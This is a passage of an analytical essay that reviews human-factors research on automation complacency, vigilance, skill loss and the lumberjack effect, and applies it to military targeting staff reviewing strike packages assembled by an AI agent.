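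*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) argues that a recommendation pushes pilots to reason backward from the answer. It proposes a system that continuously helps pilots evaluate their surroundings, even in normal flight, without recommending anything, so that they reason forward from the situation. For targeting staff, that might mean an agent that flags the age of every no-strike entry and every conflict between informants but never writes "missile store".

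The group behind the flight-planning studies also worked on software that responds only after the person has started on a solution. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critiquing system as a program that critiques a user's partial or finished solution to a problem. Such a program can work with limited knowledge. The centre considers it well suited to fields too open-ended to capture completely in software and to users unwilling to hand over the decision, and both descriptions fit targeting.

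The group tested the idea in blood banking. Before a transfusion, medical technologists have to identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's cells. They test the patient's blood against cells of known types and rule out antibodies one by one. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared two groups of technologists on four such cases. One group had an expert system that criticised their work, and the other had no decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often, and chance alone would produce so large a difference fewer than five times in a million.

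That is much stronger statistical evidence than the third storm provides, but it addresses a different question. The technologists without the critic had no help, so the study shows only that a critic is better than nothing. A targeting staff would be choosing between a critic and a system that gives its answer first. Antibody identification also has a correct answer and well-understood rules for reaching it, so a critic can point out that a technologist has ruled out an antibody on weak evidence. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether trucks at a loading door are delivering missiles or pipes, although a critic could easily check that someone had dated the clinic's entry and accounted for both informants.

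If a critic misses a mistake, the person still has her own answer, which she reached by working through the evidence. This is a clear advantage over an agent that writes the package, whose mistakes become the reviewer's starting point. A critic can still do harm by objecting to a correct answer, especially if the person has come to trust its objections.

A critic saves none of the hours it takes to build a package, because the person does all of the original work and then reads the objections. An armed force that buys agents to produce packages faster would lose most of the benefit it paid for. In deliberate targeting, the staff might accept the extra work for the few packages where a mistake would do most harm, such as those with a clinic nearby. In dynamic targeting, they would often have no time for it. Wrong recommendations have also misled people in simulated targeting, so dynamic targeting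 is not safe from the problem.

Having the analyst write down a quick opinion of the warehouse before she opens the agent's file would take less effort, but it may not be enough. In the first storm, one pilot with the request version looked at the radar and said he wanted to go north before he asked the computer for a route. When the route appeared, he said it was about what he had in mind, checked it for turbulence and rain, and took it. His view was correct as far as it went, but "north" was too general to make him examine the leg that ran close to the storm. An analyst who writes "probably a missile store" before reading the package may be in the same position. She would do better to write down who is in the clinic at 02:00 and how she knows, which she cannot do without opening the entry.

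## Air traffic controllers and pilots who watch instead of act

The flight planners examined one route at a time and could take as long as they liked within the session. Controllers and pilots more often monitor a continuous process that may fail at any moment or never. Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) reports that it usually declines in the laboratory, mostly within the first 15 minutes. But people also miss failures for reasons unrelated to how long they have been watching, and those reasons matter more to someone who reads target packages.

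### Gauges that a computer watched

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the experiment in detail in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy.

Twenty-four adults did three flight tasks on one screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the level steady, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. A gauge's pointer drifted off centre sixteen times in every ten-minute block. The computer usually detected the fault and reset the pointer. If it did not, the person had ten seconds to press a key. All participants knew that the computer sometimes missed faults and that they were expected to catch them.

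The computer's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of that group, and 9 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between catching 14 and 9 from block to block.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. People whose computer kept changing caught more than 80 percent of its misses after the fourth block, while those whose computer stayed the same caught only about a third. When the researchers switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still did worse than the first.

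The most likely cause is that people who saw the same machine behave the same way formed a fixed opinion of it early on and then checked it less. This is deference, one of the ways in which the warehouse reviewer could fail. The length of the watch cannot explain the result, because both groups watched equally long, and skill cannot explain it either, because both had detected faults well by hand during practice.

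Among people whose computer's reliability stayed constant, those with the more reliable computer did no worse than those with the less reliable one, so the experiment does not show that complacency grows with reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. People who monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid had also caught the aid's occasional failures as efficiently as they caught the same conflicts without it. The effect seems to require other work that competes for attention. An officer who only reviews packages may therefore be less prone to complacency than one who reviews them while running a strike.

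A reliable computer with a poor supervisor can still detect more faults overall than an unreliable computer. If people catch a third of the faults the computer misses, the combined detection rate is about 92 percent with a computer that detects 14 of 16 faults, compared with about 71 percent with one that detects 9. Making an agent less reliable to keep its reviewers alert would therefore be a mistake.

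### Controllers who stopped separating aircraft

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots where to fly. In the 1990s, aviation authorities considered Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their distance from other aircraft. Controllers would watch for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested professional controllers in both roles in a simulator. The controllers took longer to detect conflicts when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it.

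This resembles the navigation experiment, but the people were experts and had to find the problem themselves. Controllers in another simulation had lower situation awareness when they monitored, and it fell further as traffic grew. They did not notice the decline, so asking targeting reviewers whether they still feel aware of the situation may not reveal a similar loss.

The monitoring controllers had no machine to defer to, so deference does not explain their slowness. A controller who has told an aircraft to climb knows where it is going and why, but when the pilot decides, the controller has to infer both from the radar.

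Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, then gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts for them. In the first of two experiments the aid was reliable, and controllers did better with less mental effort. In the second it was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better by hand than with the aid. This result is stronger than the one with the gauges because it includes a comparison with unaided work. But it rests on a single conflict, a basis as narrow as the third storm in the flight planner study.

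Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers detect 90 percent of conflicts by hand, 98 percent when the aid is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. The aid then adds 8 percentage points when it is right and subtracts 40 when it is wrong, so it raises the average detection rate as long as it is wrong in fewer than one in six conflicts. An aid that is wrong once in a hundred conflicts is well below that limit. But controllers would still miss half of the conflicts it got wrong, compared with one in ten by hand, so if the aid always fails on the same kind of conflict, they would detect that kind less often than they did without it.

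### Pilots whose thoughts were elsewhere

Airlines divide cockpit work between a pilot who flies and a pilot who monitors. The monitoring pilot must call out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. Casner and Schooler watched 16 working Boeing 747 pilots do this in a full-motion simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else.

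The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 percent), and only one pilot made all nine. Pilots made 42 percent of the callouts that came due while they were talking or operating equipment, and 82 percent of those that came due while they were only monitoring. They were thinking about something other than the flight in 36 percent of the checks made while they monitored.

The pilots did about as well on the last callout of a segment as on the first, and their thoughts wandered as much at the beginning as later. The segments averaged only 16 or 17 minutes, which is usually long enough for laboratory subjects to start doing worse but too short to rule out a decline over hours. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how seldom a flight needs their attention and start daydreaming at once.

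When the automation flies, both pilots are watching it, though one is nominally flying and the other nominally monitoring. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 21 percent of checks when they were nominally flying and in 41 percent when they were nominally monitoring, although they spent a similar share of their time on other duties in both roles. Being responsible for the flight seems to have held their attention even when they had little to do. An analyst who must sign an agent's package as her own might likewise read it more closely than one who signs as its second reader, though nobody has tested this with targeting staff.

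The monitoring pilot's thoughts wandered about as often when the other pilot flew by hand (33 percent of checks) as when the other pilot used full automation (37 percent). Part of the problem therefore comes from checking anyone's work, even a colleague's, so lawyers and commanders must already face it when they review packages that analysts built.

The missed callouts are weaker evidence than the daydreaming, because a pilot may have seen the altitude and forgotten to say it. Daydreaming did not always lead to misses, either. On approaches, pilots did most of their daydreaming in the gaps between one altitude and the next, and those who reported it had made 12 of their 13 previous callouts. Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 misses to distraction or daydreaming but could not explain the other 12.

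Having more people watch does not necessarily help. In 2013 an airliner slowed to an unsafe speed and crashed on approach to San Francisco. Casner and Schooler point out that four pilots were in the cockpit and that the speed was on an instrument in plain view.

### Why people miss rare failures

The computer in the gauge experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than real systems do. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Many people who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early, so the length of the watch did matter here.

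When signals are rare, people can miss a larger share of them even if their attention never flags. Signal detection theory explains how. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) ranks it among the most successful quantitative theories of human performance. The theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell a signal from noise) from her response bias (how much evidence she needs before she reports a signal).

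Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each package looks. The impressions follow a bell curve, and flawed packages look worse than sound ones by two standard deviations on average. She objects when her impression passes a threshold. To minimize the expected harm from her mistakes, she should set the threshold 1 + ½ ln(*R*) standard deviations above the average sound package. *R* is the number of sound packages for each flawed one, divided by how many times worse it is to miss a flaw than to object needlessly. The values in the table come from this formula.

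| Flawed packages | Cost of a miss, compared with a needless objection | Flaws she catches | Sound packages she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 times | 44% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer has the same skill in every row. In the second row she catches one flaw in ten because flaws are so rare that a package that alarms her is usually sound. To catch 84 percent again, she has to stop about 16 sound packages for every flawed one she reviews. Her colleagues will notice these false alarms, and she may come under pressure to raise her threshold again.

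People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. The effect can shrink when people can correct a hasty answer, as package reviewers usually can.

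This affects how a staff should test its reviewers. If a tester plants errors in one package out of five, reviewers will soon expect errors and look for them. Their detection rate in the test will be higher than in ordinary work, where perhaps one package in several hundred is badly wrong.

### A stack of files is not a radar screen

Participants in the gauge experiment had ten seconds to notice a drifting pointer, and an altitude callout is useless once the aircraft has passed the altitude. A targeting package remains available, so a reviewer whose thoughts wander can reread a paragraph. Misses from looking away at the wrong moment should therefore be much less common in deliberate targeting than in a cockpit.

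The decline over a long watch carries over least to package review. A reviewer who goes through forty packages in a shift may also get worse, but from the fatigue of reading, and the vigilance experiments are a poor guide to how fast that happens. The single failure that people missed late in the half hour is also among the results that carry over least.

The results of the gauge experiment and the imperfect conflict aid depend on people trusting a reliable machine. Reviewers can easily develop the same trust, because they receive one sound package after another from a source that always writes in the same way. The effect of rarity also carries over, since luggage searchers judge separate items, as reviewers do. The controllers' slower detection carries over in part, because reviewers did not make the choices in the package and have to reconstruct the reasons for them.

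Dynamic targeting combines both kinds of problem. An officer with a live video feed, a radio and a package that expires in ten minutes can overlook people walking into the yard as well as the date on the clinic's entry.

### The dispute over complacency

Some researchers think it is unfair to call the people who supervise these machines "complacent". In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that missed failures alone don't show complacency. An operator with several things to watch should look least often at the one that almost never fails, so she will miss some brief failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. Calling her complacent blames her for being unable to watch everything at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and then show that she checked less often.

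Critics mentioned earlier called complacency a folk concept. Wang and Pinto count it among an operator's hidden states, which they say people understand in a general way but have trouble defining or measuring. Moray and Inagaki's standard partly answers the critics because it uses a checking rate, which can be counted.

The gauge experiment does not meet the standard, because it counted detections rather than glances and set no optimal rate. But two of its results are hard to explain if people were sampling sensibly. People whose constant computer missed seven faults in every block had much more reason to check than people whose computer missed two, yet the two subgroups performed alike. People with the changing computer caught far more faults without doing measurably worse at the joystick or fuel tasks, so the others do not seem to have gained anything by checking less. However, each subgroup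 had so few people that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

An optimal checking rate is easier to work out for files than for gauges. A check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the package contains a given flaw, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the harm if it is missed, and *c* what is lost by making the check. Suppose one clinic entry in 500 is dangerously out of date, a five-minute check finds four out of five of these, and an undetected one would lead to a strike on an occupied ward. Staff would spend about 52 hours checking for each such strike they prevented. Few commanders would call that too much, so a reviewer who skips the check in deliberate targeting is complacent by Moray and Inagaki's test. She would not be complacent if she skipped an equally long check on a building number that doesn't affect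 where the weapon lands. In dynamic targeting, *c* may include losing the target, so skipping even the clinic check could sometimes be defensible.

But she has to know *p*, and she can learn it only from packages that somebody has checked thoroughly. If she approves two hundred packages without opening the sources, she learns almost nothing about how many were sound. If an update to the agent then raises the rate of stale entries from one in 500 to one in 20, she will keep checking at the same rate. A staff could guard against this by fully checking a random sample of packages, including ones that look good.

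## Process control: a laboratory trade-off and the nuclear simulator studies that did not find it

Full automation reduced people's understanding in the navigation experiment but improved it in the one with the coloured boxes. Results from small experiments can vary like this even when a general rule holds. In 2014, human-factors researchers looked for such a rule by combining 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They concluded that the more of a task a machine does, the better the performance while the machine works and the worse the performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder.

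The strongest evidence against the trade-off comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control-room automation. They analysed how licensed nuclear reactor crews worked in a full-scale simulator and did not find it. If trained crews do not show the trade-off, experiments on students may be a poor guide to how targeting staff perform.

### How the 18 experiments add up

The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They kept experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis partly summarizes evidence already described here, because it includes four of the same experiments: the two by Endsley and her colleagues on roads and boxes, the one with the remote-controlled robot, and Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with the conflict aid.

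The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment. Manual control got rank 0, and a machine ranked higher if it did more within a stage or also took over a later stage. This method could not rank a machine that does a lot of analysis against one that does little analysis but suggests an action, and none of the 18 experiments compared the two. The meta-analysis therefore does not show whether a targeting staff would be safer with an agent that assembles all the evidence and recommends nothing, or with one that leaves the evidence to the analyst but proposes a weapon.

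The researchers also ranked the conditions by their results, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. They compared this ranking with the expected one using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. For example, four conditions make six pairs. If five pairs come out in the expected order and one ties, tau is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. The table shows the average tau over the experiments that measured each outcome.

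| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, unchanged in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in 5, about the same in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in 6, unchanged in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in 5, unchanged in 4, higher in 2 |

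These averages measure how consistently the results point one way, not how large the effects are. An experiment with two conditions scores 1 if the difference between them is significant, however small, and 0 (no relation) if it is not. The controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment detected a conflict better by hand than with an inaccurate aid, but the experiment scores 0 because the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

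The benefit of automation while it works is well established. If automation made no difference, an average that high would occur about once in 2,000 times. The drawbacks are less certain. In the published statistics, the equivalent probability is about 3 in 100 for performance after a breakdown and 5 in 100 for situation awareness. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they covered only a change in the predicted direction. For workload, the probability is more than 10 in 100.

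The row for breakdowns covers only machines that stopped completely, leaving people to do the task by hand. When a machine kept running but gave wrong advice, the researchers counted it as lost situation awareness if a person followed the advice or missed a problem the machine had not flagged. By that rule, a reviewer who approves the strike near the clinic because she trusts the agent has lost situation awareness, even if she knew how old the clinic's entry was. The rule conflates deference with not knowing the situation. It also means inferring a state of mind from an error, which Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. The usual danger in a target package is a file that reads well but contains a mistake, and neither row measures quite the right thing for that.

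### The line between analysing and choosing

The researchers then looked for why some experiments showed a stronger trade-off than others. Expertise, the number of other tasks and the type of display made no visible difference. The trade-off seemed to depend on whether the machine only gathered and analysed information or also helped to choose an action. In the six experiments that compared machines of both kinds, the average tau rose to +0.68 for performance while the machine worked and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers attributed this to the generation effect, in which people who choose an action for themselves know the situation better.

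The warehouse agent is past this line because it identifies the building and also recommends a strike at 02:00. A force that took the finding at face value would have its agents present the evidence without recommending a strike.

However, only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. They were reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011), with taus of −0.82 and −1. The most striking number in the meta-analysis is thus an average of two results, and the researchers found the line only after seeing the data.

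### A simulated life-support plant

The 2012 experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The operator has to keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits while doing other small tasks. Manzey and colleagues compared manual control with three versions of an aid for handling system faults. One only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair as well.

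The results fit the lumberjack effect about as well as any in the meta-analysis. The more the aid did, the better people performed while it worked (tau +0.91) and the lower their workload was (−0.91), but the worse they performed when they had to go back to manual control (−0.82).

The experiment's detailed results, though, give less support to separating analysis from choice. Participants had difficulty returning to manual control with the version that carried out the repair, but they showed complacency and automation bias with all three versions, including the one that only gave a diagnosis. An agent that identified a missile store without recommending a strike might therefore leave the staff better able to carry on without it, but they could still accept a wrong identification.

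Manzey and colleagues also studied how people come to follow a false diagnosis. Some did not open all the readings they needed to check it. Others opened them and noticed the contradiction but discounted it, and some looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. An organisation would therefore have to ask its reviewers what the sources showed, as well as log which ones they opened.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used the same kind of plant to test whether seeing an aid fail in training makes people check more. Twenty-four people worked with an aid that diagnosed faults, and some of them had seen it fail during training. Confirming each diagnosis required certain readings, and the researchers recorded how many of these each person opened. This measure comes close to Moray and Inagaki's standard for complacency, because it compares the checks people made with the checks the task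 required. People generally checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to check least. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more.

None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people this way, so its averages come from people who had never seen a failure in training. Targeting staff could easily copy the method by including packages with known errors in a training course. There is some reason for optimism, because Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. But laboratory sessions are short, so Bahner and colleagues' result cannot show whether a reviewer would still be checking after two hundred sound packages.

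### Licensed crews and a valve that stayed open

Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two tested military personnel on tasks that were at least partly new to them. The other two tested working air traffic controllers and airline pilots, but only the one with controllers measured performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence about how professionals perform when automation fails.

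Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tried to fill this gap in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They used data from a 2002 experiment at Halden, Norway, in which eight crews of three licensed operators used a simulator of Forsmark 3, a Swedish nuclear reactor.

Reactor crews work from written procedures that tell them what to check and do, and in what order. The experimenters had crews follow these procedures at four levels of automation, from doing everything by hand to having a computer do most of it. In each scenario, a valve in the pressure-relief system stayed open when it should have closed. The experimenters measured how fast and how well the crews dealt with the fault, how heavy they found the workload, and how well they understood the situation. To test understanding, they asked operators at the end of a scenario which of eight plant readings had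 been important.

More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at handling the stuck valve, and it did not change their workload. Their situation awareness scores rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

The operators' own opinions were less favourable. As the computer did more, they reported more trouble staying in the loop and rated their cooperation with it lower. In statistics presented at a conference (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*), the level of automation accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in ratings of cooperation, 20 percent for being out of the loop, and 11 percent for situation awareness, after setting aside stable differences between operators. The level of automation thus affected the operators' opinions more than their situation awareness, which improved despite their complaints.

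The same talk covered another simulator study, from 2009, in which the automation started a cold reactor and brought it up to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts searched the recordings and found 17 probable cases of a crew falling out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these cases and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. However, the experimenters had not varied how much the automation did, so there was no group with less automation for comparison.

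Another study, at the French utility EDF, did find part of the trade-off. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing failed, but automation had no effect on how they handled failures, on their situation awareness or on their workload. If each participant worked at every level of automation, the published statistic implies that only six people took part. The talk reporting the study also describes them inconsistently, as licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another.

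### The argument with Kaber and Wickens

The dispute began before the Halden results were published. In 2018 Kaber, who had run the experiment with the boxes, reviewed the research on levels of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he agreed that the framework's predictions had been inconsistent but wanted to keep it because it was convenient, designers had nothing better, and finer distinctions between levels might improve it.

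Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that researchers had been refining this one for 65 years. They suspected that the idea of levels of automation was at fault. They had re-examined six reactor scenarios that experts had classified by level in 1998, counting what each automatic device did and for how long. By changing the formula, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios. They also described a meeting of drilling engineers at which a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. But they accepted that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple work that students can learn in a few hours.

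This criticism also applies to package review. An agent that assembles a package may follow an analyst's search plan or decide for itself what to look for, and the two might affect her understanding very differently. The ranking in the meta-analysis is too coarse to separate them.

Wickens and colleagues objected to the Halden paper's design in 2020. Their most important objection was that the valve failed while the procedure software kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself stops or gives bad advice. It would not be surprising if software that helps crews manage faults did no harm when there was a fault to manage.

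Skraaning and Jamieson later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions of this kind are too narrow. In several air accidents, the automation did what its designers intended but received false data or met a situation they had not foreseen. Their argument is reasonable, since a pilot needs to cope with such an event whatever researchers call it. But their own classification seems to have changed. A table in their 2018 reply to Kaber lists task performance in a Halden experiment as routine, while the 2020 paper treats task performance in what appears to be the same experiment as performance in a failure.

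This distinction matters for targeting staff. Suppose the agent correctly reports that the clinic is empty at night, and then an ambulance brings patients to the tents. As with the stuck valve, the aid worked correctly but the situation changed afterward. The Halden studies give some reason to hope that trained people would notice. If the agent had instead relied on the 26-month-old entry, the aid would have been wrong, and the Halden studies did not test that case.

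Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness, because an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Similarly, a reviewer could correctly say that it matters who sleeps at the clinic but be wrong about who sleeps there. The crews also answered at the end, by which time they might have worked out what had happened. Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire by saying that its scores changed with the scenario, as they should, and that it had worked in another experiment. This shows that the questionnaire measures something, but probably not what a crew knew when the valve stuck.

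The critics thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight than Jamieson and Skraaning had given them. Before an arrangement causes an error, experienced people may notice that it leaves them little margin. But people can misjudge their own state, as the air traffic controllers did, so the complaints justify further investigation but do not show that performance would have suffered.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Wickens and colleagues softened their position, calling it an open issue whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

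### What eight crews can show

The Halden experiment did not find a loss of performance, but its design made one hard to detect. By a standard power calculation, a comparison of two levels of automation across eight crews has about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. For an 80% chance, the difference would need to be more than twice as large. Each crew also met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the valve was very unlikely to surprise them after the first.

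Other studies that Jamieson and Skraaning cite against the lumberjack effect are smaller still. Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) studied the control of unmanned aircraft with six participants. When the automation was unreliable, participants were slower with more of it, but not significantly (*p* = 0.16). Cummings and Mitchell (2007) had three participants at each level of automation and found a nearly significant loss at the highest level (*p* = 0.07). These results shouldn't be counted as evidence of no effect, but they aren't evidence for it either, since small experiments often produce trends that later disappear.

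Jamieson and Skraaning had a reasonable answer to the complaint about sample size. Other experiments in the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects, and the Halden experiment was sensitive enough to detect differences in awareness and in the operators' ratings. The two researchers also saw no reason to dismiss null results, and suspected that the effect outside the laboratory was too small to matter.

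A Bayesian analysis could help here because it compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect of a stated size, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find a difference. If Wickens and colleagues had stated in advance how large a loss they expected among professionals, the Halden data might have counted against that prediction or been too few to test it. Without such a figure, the results make a very large loss less likely but leave a moderate one possible.

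Later studies of complex control have not settled the matter. Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that, at a high level of automation, performance was better and workload was lower, but situation awareness was reduced. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested experts in a realistic simulation with three levels of automation and reported that the results confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

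### What targeting staff share with a reactor crew

Several features of a control room could protect a crew from the trade-off. Targeting staff share only some of them.

| Feature | Reactor crew at Halden | Targeting staff with an agent-assembled package |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Licensed operators who know the plant | Mixed; formal qualification for estimating civilian harm |
| Teamwork | Three people watching the same plant together | Analyst, lawyer and commander reading the same file |
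| Procedures | Written steps for the faults designers foresaw | Checklists for the contents of a file, no fixed rule for weighing informants |
| Alarms | Instruments that report a fault whatever the aid does | Nothing that reports a wrong conclusion |
| Other work | Little beyond the procedure | Often several packages, and live events in dynamic targeting |

The dispute has mostly been about expertise. Licensed operators know how pressure and flow should change when a valve closes, so they can recognise a wrong reading without having carried out the preceding steps themselves. Experienced image analysts have comparable knowledge of roofs and loading doors. But reactor operators must keep in practice to hold their licences, and analysts who stop building packages may have no such requirement.

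Team members can catch each other's oversights only if they have different information. In a control room, one operator can watch the pressure while another follows the procedure, so each may notice what the other has missed. An analyst, a lawyer and a commander bring different training to a package, but if the agent has left out the second informant, none of them will read his report. If one of them had direct access to the raw reports, that person could notice the omission, as a second operator might in a control room.

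The alarms probably make the most difference. A valve that stays open changes the pressure in the plant, and the instruments show this even if the procedure software is wrong. The operators have a source of evidence that the aid did not select. A reviewer has one only if she looks for it. In the warehouse case, the tents appear in last week's image, but nothing calls attention to them. Staff could build a rough equivalent of an alarm, a separate program that uses different sources from the agent's and warns them when a no-strike entry is old or when a recent image shows something new beside a protected site. Like any alarm, it would help only with the problems its designers had thought of.

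Another possible remedy is to show people more of what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but they could not repeat the result with more agent-like automation that carried out procedures itself. Writing a package differs from operating valves, but the result is a reason not to assume that links and search logs will keep a reviewer informed merely because she can open them.

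The Halden crews also had little to do besides follow the procedure, which the gauge experiment suggests made complacency less likely. An officer with three more packages waiting and a drone feed to watch would not have the same protection.

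## Airline pilots' skills and the rules that require practice

The reactor operators at Halden were in practice when they faced the stuck valve, but an analyst who has spent two years reviewing agent-assembled packages may be out of practice. Computers have long done much of airline pilots' flying and navigating, so pilots give some idea of how much skill people lose in this position.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

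In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study of pilots who had learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and tracking the aircraft's position. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly regularly.

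Researchers tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a computer that handled navigation. They flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed which way to steer, and then by hand with only the basic instruments. They also had to navigate by radio beacon without the computer and deal with three instrument faults. The researchers had secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such faults.

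| Task | Error | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival on autopilot | Strayed from an assigned course, speed or altitude | 5 of 144 assignments |
| Arrival by hand, with steering display | Same | 16 of 144 assignments |
| Arrival by hand, basic instruments only | Same | 13 of 144 assignments |
| Navigation by radio beacon | Tuned the beacon wrongly | 1 of 16 pilots |
| | Set the wrong final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
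| | Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| | Flew the wrong heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Faulty altimeter | Strayed from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Faulty heading indicator | Strayed from the assigned heading | 6 of 16 pilots |
| False airspeed readings | Let the aircraft approach a stall | 15 of 16 pilots |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying was largely intact but their thinking skills were not. This slightly overstates how well they flew by hand. During the arrival, pilots made about three times as many errors by hand as on autopilot. The differences were not statistically significant, but a test of 16 people would miss all but large ones. Their worst hand-flying result came after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speeds.

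The navigation errors were more serious, though. Pilots who missed an altitude when flying by hand were off by less than 1,000 feet on average. Those who missed one when navigating by beacon were off by an average of 4,686 feet, because four of them read the next altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then never descended to it. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the beacon exercise without a navigation error. Lack of practice alone does not explain the difference between the two skills, because only two pilots ever practised flying with all the aids off and none practised navigating by beacon.

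The pilots remarked on the instrument faults 47 times out of 48, but they often failed to compare the faulty instrument with the others in the cockpit. Five pilots did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. A package reviewer could fail in the same way if she noticed that the tents looked odd but did not know which other source would show what they were.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment shows that their skills were weak but not that they had declined. All the pilots said, however, that they had practised beacon navigation thoroughly in training. Seven said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses, yet they handled the faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that the courses may cover only a few familiar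 failures. The same could happen to a targeting staff if its training packages always contained an out-of-date clinic entry, because reviewers would get good at checking dates but might miss other kinds of error.

If people could keep a skill by following closely while a machine does the work, reviewing packages would be a form of practice. Consistent with this idea, pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But with only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8, and pilots who were already weak at navigation may have found less in it to think about. The sample also matches the one in Casner and Schooler's daydreaming study in size, aircraft and flying hours, so the two studies may have tested the same people.

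### Recent practice and long experience

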